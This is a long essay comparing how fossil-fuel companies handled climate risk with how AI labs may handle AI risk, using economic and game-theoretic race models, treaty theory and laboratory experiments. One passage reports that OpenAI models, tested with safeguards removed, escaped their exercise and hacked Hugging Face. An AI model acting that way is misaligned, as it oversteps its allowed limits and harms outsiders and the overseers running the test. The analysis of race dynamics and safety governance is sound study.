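# Climate change and AI governance: what the corporate response to climate risk can teach about governing AI labs

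## The two problems and the comparison between them

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet. The companies that sell these fuels pay for very little of the damage. AI labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also sell products that could harm people who neither make nor buy them. The possible harms include lost jobs, computer break-ins and, some researchers believe, human extinction. Since at least 2018, researchers and journalists have looked to the fossil fuel industry's record for hints about how AI labs will behave and which laws might restrain them.

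### Externalities, public goods and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is missing from the price. Carbon dioxide is the standard example. A driver who buys petrol pays for the drilling, the refining and the transport, but neither the driver nor the oil company pays the farmer whose rains fail. The economist William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, explained in his *Banquet speech* (2018) that people burn too much fuel because emitters do not pay for the damage. His remedy is a carbon tax, which raises the price of emissions to reflect the harm they do.

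An unsafe AI release has the same structure. Suppose a lab releases a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, with safeguards that a competent criminal can bypass. The lab earns money from every subscriber, but one of them may use the model to steal records from a hospital that isn't a customer. Unless a court or a regulator makes the lab pay for that loss, the lab has too little reason to spend another three months on safeguards.

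In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, expected AI companies to underinvest in safety for this reason, among others. They compared the problem to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the owner, but they thought it would be harder to hold companies responsible for AI harms than for most other harms. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Others could exceed what any company or insurer can pay, or affect people not yet born, who cannot penalise the company.

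In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises inside sealed-off virtual machines. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. The models exploited real weaknesses outside the exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. A lab can evidently harm outsiders while it is still testing a model, before it releases anything.

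In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) defines a public good as something that costs nothing to extend to one more person and that nobody can be prevented from enjoying. A stable climate has both properties. That invites free riding, where a government that spends nothing on cutting emissions still gets most of the benefit of what other governments spend. Nordhaus reports estimates from six models in which halving emissions costs slightly more than 1% of economic output and eliminating them costs about 3.5%. Those figures assume efficient policies and the participation of every country, and realistic assumptions might double them.

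Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good in the same sense. If one lab holds back a dangerous model, everybody is a little safer, including its competitors, who can also take its customers. After an open letter in March 2023 asked labs to pause training their strongest models, the philosopher Tim Juvshik made this point in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* and took it as a reason for regulation.

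Nordhaus also distinguishes two levels at which the provision of public goods can fail. Within a country, it is hard to make the government respond to a diffuse public interest when concentrated private interests oppose it. Between countries, even a perfectly democratic government does too little if it acts alone, because most of the benefit goes abroad. The conduct of oil companies is mainly part of the domestic problem. Even if the industry had been wholly honest, governments would still have had a reason to free ride on one another.

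### Firms that will not stop and firms that cannot

Some firms harm outsiders and do not want to stop. Others would all prefer restraint but cannot trust one another to keep to it. This second problem is a coordination failure, in which all the parties end up worse off than they could be by acting together. Writers on AI often treat the two problems as one. For example, a review answer in AI Safety Book's *game theory* chapter explains AI races as a trap that leaves every racer worse off, then turns directly to pollution and climate change, where it describes the problem of making polluters pay for harm to others.

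*Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook on artint.info, gives an example in which a hundred people each choose whether to drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of damage to the environment, which all hundred share, so each of them loses 1. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Driving therefore gives the driver a net 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for walking, so anyone who decides alone drives. But if all hundred drive, each ends up with 10 − 100 = −90, whereas each would have had 1 if everyone had walked. All hundred would agree to walk if they could trust one another to do so.

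Now suppose that only five of the hundred own cars. If all five drive, each owner gets 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than the 1 they would get by walking. The other ninety-five people get 1 − 5 = −4. The owners have no coordination failure to solve, because they would turn down an agreement to walk even if somebody could guarantee that all five would honour it. A joint promise to walk benefits the owners only if enough of the damage from driving falls on them. With *n* owners, this requires 10 − *n* to be less than 1, so there must be at least ten of them.

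Askell and colleagues write that harm to outsiders is a collective action problem for producers if the outcome is also bad for the producers. They give pollution by companies as an example, but it seems doubtful that oil companies' effect on the climate meets this condition. An oil company in the 1980s stood to lose little from warming within any period it planned for and a great deal from a serious carbon tax, so it looks more like one of the five car owners.

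AI labs are harder to place because the answer depends on the harm. If the harm is fraud or unemployment, a lab is one of the five. If it is a disaster that kills everyone, the lab's own staff and shareholders are among the hundred, and its executives ought to want a binding agreement if they believe in the danger. Askell and colleagues thought that many AI companies would prefer less risk than competition leaves them with. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and they all end up in roughly the same positions with more dangerous products. Even so, a company may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes because it cannot pay out more than it has.

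The two problems need different remedies. If firms profit from harming outsiders, somebody outside has to tax, sue or regulate them, and they will probably resist. Firms in a coordination failure may ask for rules themselves, because a rule that also binds their competitors puts them at less of a disadvantage than restraining themselves alone would. But the public should not welcome every agreement between companies. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, but one that benefits customers, and that antitrust law exists to stop companies from colluding to end it.

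### Denial and delay

Two more terms describe how companies talk about danger. Denial means publicly disputing a danger despite having good internal evidence for it. Delay means accepting that a danger is real while arguing against action or postponing it.

The tobacco industry is the model for denial. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, recounts that cigarette makers set up a committee that ostensibly supported research on smoking and health, although their own research had already linked smoking to health risks. The fossil fuel industry used similar methods. *INDRA* (2026), a paper on a search tool for industry archives, lists several: sowing doubt, creating a false sense of balance, and paying for fringe contrarians, sham grassroots groups and like-minded think tanks.

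Arguments against climate action are about either science or policy. *You are right. I am ALARMED* (2020) classifies "CO2 is plant food" as an argument about science, and the argument that adapting to warming is cheaper than preventing it as one about policy. Broadly, denial uses arguments about science and delay uses arguments about policy. But the words alone never prove denial, because the definition depends on what the speaker knew. Somebody who sincerely believes that warming is natural is wrong but isn't engaged in denial. To show denial, an investigator needs the company's internal documents.

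The same caution applies to AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues, six academics, call it baseless to expect that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They may be wrong, but nothing suggests that they hold private evidence to the contrary, so they are sceptics rather than deniers. The word denial also does not fit a lab that talks freely about danger to look responsible and keep regulators away. That would be a different tactic, and it is easy to miss if we use the vocabulary of climate politics.

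### Who makes the comparison

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), made an early version of the comparison in two 2018 papers about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* considers whether people might deliberately sow doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation of the AI industry or protect research funding. The follow-up, which Baum summarises in GCRI's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, borrows remedies from research on other misinformation, including misinformation about global warming. In one parallel, Baum likened AI researchers who specialise in something other than superintelligence to television weather forecasters, whom much of the public trusts on climate even though their expertise is in short-term weather.

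Baum was describing a possibility. A later study by Baum and three co-authors, which compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, did the same. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, GCRI's summary of that study, says the fossil fuel industry's attempts to play down warming show "one path" that corporate AI could take. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes a broader claim, that nobody can rely on people in an industry to support limits that go against their own interests. It cites tobacco and oil companies, but two industries are weak evidence for such a general claim.

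In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. He gives three reasons why AI governance lags behind the talk about it: power has moved to private companies, states fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and the world handles collective action problems badly, as the climate crisis shows.

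A 2026 article in Resources, a magazine about energy and environmental policy, draws four practical lessons. Governments should act on even a small chance of catastrophe, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued for climate change. Developers should give the communities that host data centres a say and a share of the benefits. Governments should put part of any AI profits into a permanent public fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil money. They should also plan for displaced workers. Only the first lesson depends much on a likeness between AI risk and climate risk; the others would make sense for any large, disruptive industry. The writer also notes that AI companies have pushed for federal intervention for years, which is hard to reconcile with the rule in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

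Climate journalist Robinson Meyer drew the corporate parallel most directly in Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (September 2026). The article opens with an unnamed giant company whose researcher becomes convinced that its products threaten humanity. The description brings Anthropic to mind, but Meyer then turns to Exxon, whose scientists warned its executives about warming decades ago. The parallel holds for the warning, but Anthropic says publicly that its technology could be catastrophic, while the case against Exxon rests largely on the gap between what its scientists told executives and what the company told everybody else.

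Meyer wrote a week after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. The comparison then spread quickly. In *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen*, Toggweiler (2026) urged Swiss readers not to repeat the mistakes of climate change with AI. By October the comparison had reached the general news, in The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

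Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the pairing of climate change with an AI apocalypse. They regard the first as an established danger and the second as speculation, and they worry that the race to build AGI will itself speed up warming, because fossil fuels will supply most of the extra electricity. If they are right, the comparison can't rest on an AI apocalypse. It can still rest on the kind of harm to outsiders that economists call an externality, such as the Hugging Face break-in, for which they hold OpenAI fully responsible.

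### What an argument from analogy has to show

In an argument from analogy, people take a case whose outcome they know and infer that a newer case with some of the same features will turn out similarly. The inference works only if the shared features produced the known outcome and the differences between the cases do not cancel the effect of those features.

A long list of similarities is therefore less useful than it seems. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that the two risks are similar enough to draw lessons. Among its reasons are that both problems produce many harms through a single channel (greenhouse gases or AI capabilities) and that both have many contributing sources. Those observations are fair, but neither explains why oil companies behaved as they did. The essay also notes a difference that matters more for explaining their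 behavior. For much of the history of the climate movement, few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem, while many AI practitioners acknowledge theirs.

Chesterman tests a different analogy, between AI and nuclear technology. Chesterman had proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Both technologies can do great good and great harm, which supports the analogy, but governments negotiated the nuclear agency while people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has produced no comparable horror. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and Chesterman expects that weaponised AI will be neither. If fear and ease of inspection made the nuclear agency possible, the resemblance between the technologies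 is weak support for a similar AI agency.

Even in the older case, it can be hard to show that corporate doubt campaigns caused decades of inaction. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* concedes that change on tobacco might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money. The paper uses a computer model of the campaign to strengthen the causal link, which suggests how little the historical record could settle by itself. Anyone who predicts that AI labs will stall regulation the way oil companies did faces the same difficulty.

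The comparison between fossil fuel companies and AI labs contains at least six claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

1. AI labs face the same incentives as fossil fuel companies. This is weaker to the extent that the labs expect to suffer from the harm themselves.
2. The labs learn of dangers early and in private. It matters here whether outside researchers can find the same dangers without the labs' help.
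3. The labs deny those dangers. Only a gap between internal evidence and public statements would establish this.
4. The labs disclose late. The relevant evidence is the time between a discovery and its publication, and whether a law forced the publication.
5. Their voluntary promises are weak. A promise that a lab keeps when keeping it is expensive would count against this.
6. The remedies carry over. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from an AI model. Lawsuits, disclosure rules and treaties each rest on conditions of their own.

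## Economic models of why firms underspend on safety

Whether a firm will pay for safety depends largely on how much of the harm it would suffer itself and how much business it would lose by being more careful than its rivals. Oil companies and AI labs may differ on both, and a small example shows why that matters for the choice of remedy.

### Five firms and a safeguard

Suppose an industry has five firms, and each can spend 10 on a safeguard that cuts the expected harm from its product (the size of the harm times its probability) by 100. Each safeguard saves society more than it costs, so all five firms should install one.

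In Case A, each of the five firms bears 1 of the 100 and people outside the industry bear the other 95. A firm that installs the safeguard pays 10 to save itself 1, so none of them does. A pact to install it wouldn't help, because each firm would pay 10 and save only 1 on each of the five products, or 5 in total.

In Case B, each firm bears 12 of the harm from every product. Spending 10 on the safeguard saves a firm 12, so each firm installs it unprompted.

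Case C keeps the harms of Case B and adds competition. A firm that skips the safeguard while its rivals install it gains 15 in market advantage, and a firm that installs it alone loses 15. If the other four install it, the fifth gets 50 by installing it too and 63 by skipping. If the other four skip, it loses 13 by installing and loses nothing by skipping. If skipping also brings an advantage of 15 when only some of the others install, every firm does better by skipping whatever its rivals do. All five therefore skip, and each forgoes the 50 it would get if they all installed the safeguard.

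| One firm's gain or loss, compared with nobody installing | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five install | −5 | 50 | 50 |
| It skips, the other four install | 4 | 48 | 63 |
| It installs, the other four skip | −9 | 2 | −13 |

Case C is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) defines by two conditions: each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. Case A meets only the first condition.

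Case C becomes a stag hunt if customers start to avoid firms that lack the safeguard, so that a lone skipper gains no advantage while a lone installer still loses 15. If the other four firms install the safeguard, the fifth now gets 50 by joining them and only 48 by skipping, but if the others skip, it still does best to skip. The name comes from a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together and will settle for a hare if they doubt one another. Nobody has to punish defectors, but each firm needs good reason to expect that the others will install the safeguard.

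The remedy for Case A is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Here, each firm without the safeguard pays 99. Skipping the safeguard then costs a firm 100 in total, while installing it costs 10, so the firm installs it. Any charge above 9 would have the same effect in this example, but a regulator rarely knows what safety costs each firm. If the charge equals the full outside harm, a firm whose safeguard costs 60 will install it, and a firm whose safeguard costs 150 will pay the tax instead, which is also better for society. The regulator needs to know only the size of the harm, but that may be the hardest number to find for AI.

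In Case C, an enforced pact would solve the firms' problem. A fine of more than 13 for skipping makes every firm install, and each ends up with 50. A promise without enforcement changes nothing, because each firm still gains 13 by breaking it. The same is true of countries. According to *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, if governments can go back on their commitments, these are "cheap talk" and the original failure returns. A Pigouvian tax would also solve Case C, because the harm to others, 88, is far more than the 13 a firm gains by skipping. A pact would not solve Case A, because the firms would refuse to sign it.

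### Where oil companies and AI labs fit

Oil companies fit Case A, like the five car owners in the driving example, so the carbon tax that Nordhaus recommends is the right kind of remedy. Oil producers may gain from an agreement to pump less, but only through higher prices, as any cartel does.

AI labs are in Case A for harms such as fraud, but they may be in Case C for a disaster that would destroy the labs too, and their leaders sometimes talk as if they are. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A firm in Case C or in a stag hunt would have these preferences, but they were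 easy to express because neither man was being offered such an agreement.

Labs often sell their models to other companies, which build competing products on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain and finds another reason a lab may invest too little in safety: it doesn't collect the full value of the improvement. The companies that buy the model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they compete. Rivalry works against safety in Case C, but it can favour safety when safer products win customers.

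### Barrett on treaties that nobody can enforce

Some problems lie between Case A and Case B. A pact among the five firms is worth signing once each bears more than 2 of the harm from each product, because avoiding that harm from all five products saves each firm more than the 10 it spends. Without a pact, a firm will spend only if it bears more than 10 of the harm from its own product. Between 2 and 10, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma even if they don't compete for customers. Governments dealing with climate change are often in this position.

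No world government exists to make countries cooperate, so the economist Scott Barrett studied self-enforcing treaties, which hold together only because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his models, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

In a version with five countries instead of five firms, each country bears 4 of the harm from each country's emissions. If all five sign a treaty and spend 10 each on cuts, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. But a country that leaves still gets 16 from the other four and pays nothing, so it leaves. A treaty of four also fails, because a member gets 16 − 10 = 6 but would get 12 by leaving. A treaty of three holds. If one member left, the other two would get only 8 each from their joint cuts, less than the cost of 10,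 so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. The result is three members who gain 2 each and two free riders who gain 12 each. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, describes this as a carrot and a stick. Members do more when a country joins and less when it leaves, although doing less also hurts them.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, added that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200. The five-country example follows the same pattern. If each country bears 6 of the harm, two members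 are enough to make cuts worthwhile, and no others join. If each bears 2.1, all five join and stay, but the larger treaty achieves less because each country gains only 0.5.

The threat of catastrophe can make a treaty easier to sustain because, as Barrett (2013) puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. Barrett illustrates this in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* with a game in which six players have €40 each. If they contribute €120 in total, they avert a disaster; otherwise each loses whatever it has left with probability 0.9. A treaty can ask each player for €20. Suppose one refuses to join. If the disaster isn't averted, a player that contributes nothing can expect to keep only a tenth of its €40, or €4, so the refuser would be willing to pay up to €36 to complete the total. The other five can therefore contribute €84 and leave the refuser to pay the rest. The refuser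 would then keep €4 instead of the €20 it would keep under the treaty, so it joins.

This works only if everyone knows where the threshold is. If countries don't know the total they need, one country's withdrawal makes catastrophe only somewhat more likely, and that country bears only part of the extra risk, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experiments with a similar result. This is discouraging for AI because nobody knows what level of capability makes a catastrophe possible.

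Governments can also change the payoffs. *Earth stewardship* credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly to its threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. It also notes that Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would give one another trade benefits. According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, an effective treaty has to give countries reasons to ratify deep commitments, remain members and comply. A pact among AI labs would likewise need to give labs reasons to accept deep commitments, stay in the pact and comply with it.

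### An early model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival's success, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

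Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *se*ε/μ. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and have a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams have an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity *e*, they choose full safety.

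Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams can see each other's capability. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't use the information to cooperate by slowing down when a rival does.

### When firms can pace each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, the firms respond to each other continually. The paper appeared in September 2026, as several heads of AI labs were calling for a slower pace.

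Each firm raises its capability at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard λ is the rate at which disaster arrives, so a hazard of 2% a year means roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year. The hazard may grow as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold, but a constant λ is enough to show the main result.

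A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), so its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must be larger than α − β for total discounted profits to be finite.

Let both firms start exactly on the threshold, with capability zero. If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, and each firm's profits at time *t* are exp(*g*(α − β)*t*). They face no danger, so the present value of each firm's profits is

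∫ exp(−*rt* + *g*(α − β)*t*) d*t* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)),

with the integral running from now to the end of time. If they race, profits grow faster, as exp((α − β)*t*), but the firms survive to time *t* only with probability exp(−λ*t*). The value is

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good if its denominator is no larger, which means *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to

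λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Two firms will jointly prefer to pace if the hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth that comes from racing.

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and a time unit of ten years, the firms discount at 30% a year. Their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace, so the cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year. There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% a year.

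| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 years' current profits | 4.5 | Racing |
| 9% | 4.0 | 3.4 | Pacing or racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 2.9 | Pacing |

When both firms give up a unit of capability, each loses only α − β in profit growth, because its rival is weaker too. A leader that gives it up alone loses the full α but avoids λ/(1 − *g*) of accumulated hazard, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold at speed 1 − *g*. It will therefore slow down against a rival that always races only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, which is the upper cutoff. Permanent racing by both firms is an equilibrium only below this cutoff, and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is an equilibrium only above the lower one. Between the cutoffs both are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt.

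If safety research raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% a year and from 10% to 4% a year. At a hazard of 3%, firms that could only race can now pace, because they give up less growth by waiting for safety to advance.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing without much goodwill by threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed path. But the threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Labs use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it, when rivals first see it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, so pacing in the middle range survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the formula for the longest tolerable lag gives about six years at a hazard of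 9% a year, but less than eleven months at 6%. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer to pace together, but each gains by cheating, so secrecy turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could commit to revealing internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two models deal with different information. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how close the race is, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's learn whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm would like to stop second. If each has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, faster detection can still make matters worse at first, because a firm loses less by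 waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

The pacing result also assumes that the firms know where the safety threshold lies and care only about their own lost profits. Barrett's climate results suggest that cooperation would be harder if the firms did not know the threshold. At a hazard of 4% a year, both firms in the numerical example would race, despite a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster within ten years. A pact would not change that, because both prefer racing. Everyone else is in the position of the outsiders in Case A.

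### The "suicide region"

A model from December 2025 reaches a much darker conclusion. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two rivals, such as the United States and China, who can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader gets a prize *V* minus a share *S* that goes to the follower. Otherwise both suffer ruin, *D*. The payoffs are

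leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player wants to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The ruin term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The player deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

With *I* = 10, π = 0.5, *D* = 100 and *S* = 0 (the winner takes everything), each player will rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 20, but a leader can expect to come out ahead only if it exceeds 120. Between 20 and 120, which Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. At a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, the suicide region stretches from 20 to 1,020.

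A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. With *D* = 100, going first then seems to reduce the expected loss from ruin by an extra 10. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small.

The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes mainly from different assumptions about what happens when a player waits. In Tan's model, if a player waits, the rival deploys with the same chance of ruin, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. In Tan's treatment of nuclear deterrence, by contrast, waiting preserves the peace, the follower's payoff is about zero, and a larger *D* does deter a first strike. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can likewise remain safe together, because each can see that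 the other has slowed down and can slow down in return.

Other assumptions have the same effect. In Tan's model, a single deployment settles everything, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning profits and can change speed at any time. A pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model also lets safety catch up. In Tan's model, the chance of safety improves with time, but Tan compares the payoffs from leading and following at the same moment, so the comparison includes no safety gain from waiting. If waiting raised that chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the ruin terms would no longer cancel, and the advantage of waiting would grow with *D*.

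Tan addresses the conflict with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that high enough risk turns the race into a coordination game. He replies that their model describes players who have yet to start racing, whereas his players are already in a race. His description fits the US and China today, but either might still respond if the other visibly slowed down. The suicide region is best read as a warning about races in which the players cannot observe or influence each other.

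Tan's remedies resemble those for the five firms. One is a liability of 2*D*, which the leader would post as collateral before deployment. It acts as a Pigouvian charge, although it counts only harm to the two players. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to get about 45% of it for the leader to wait as long as is best for the two jointly. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral for a disaster that destroyed the world, so liability suits disasters that people survive.

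### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what makes labs hurry. In the model, three labs compete during the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

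Gan explains the difference by asking how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, labs accept a month that removes 0.25 percentage points of accumulated hazard, enough to offset the loss from discounting. A lab on its own counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires 0.75 points. The contest for commercial leadership raises this to 8.3 points. In the model, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk. If each lab already counts all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%.

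These percentages are not estimates of the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. The more useful finding is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. Requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster.

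### Whether time changes the game

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma and later becomes a stag hunt. As damage accumulates, a stable climate becomes the best outcome for every country, and countries cooperate if they trust one another. The essay claims that AI remains a prisoner's dilemma because capabilities do not run out like fish stocks, the race may have only one round, and rivals can't see each other's failures.

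The climate half of this claim is doubtful. In the earlier example, five countries each bear 4 of the harm from one another's emissions. If the damage doubles, so that each bears 8, still no country will spend 10 alone, and the self-enforcing treaty shrinks from three members to two. If the damage grows until each bears 12, they are in Case B, where each acts regardless of the others. Cheaper clean energy would also take them there. Something like this helped to save the ozone layer. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, the expected benefits of the Montreal Protocol outweighed the costs for most countries and justified some influential states in acting alone. The five countries never play a stag hunt, because the value of a country's own spending doesn't depend on what the others do. Rising damage doesn't create a stag hunt by itself, though a known threshold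 or a trade penalty for outsiders could.

The AI half holds only if the winner can take everything and keep it. The essay acknowledges that if a lab that races will probably lose control of what it builds, the prize for racing shrinks and the game moves towards a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh work out a version of that possibility in their middle range. Dasdan scores AI governance as a harder coordination problem than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs, but the index is a heuristic built on ratings of how severe each condition is. It can't determine which game the labs are playing, because that depends on the hazard and on what the labs can see of one another.

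Cooperation on AI could also become harder over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are already far above the safety threshold keep racing, even under strategies that would have kept them all at the threshold. Pausing until safety caught up would sacrifice too much growth, and the firms would remain in danger while they waited.

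## Laboratory experiments on shared catastrophe and AI races

Game theory describes how self-interested players should act, but real people often act differently. Since 2008, researchers have used small games with real money to test whether groups will pay to prevent a shared loss. An experiment that began in 2024 applied the same method to an AI race.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

The standard game comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students played in groups of six, with €40 each and a group target of €120, the same sums as in Barrett's catastrophe example. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached the target, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their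 remaining money, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 at a 90% chance of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups facing a 10% chance were therefore right to keep their money. The five groups that missed the target at 90% failed, because success would have left each player with €20, five times as much as they could expect if nobody paid.

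*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although this had no effect on committed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

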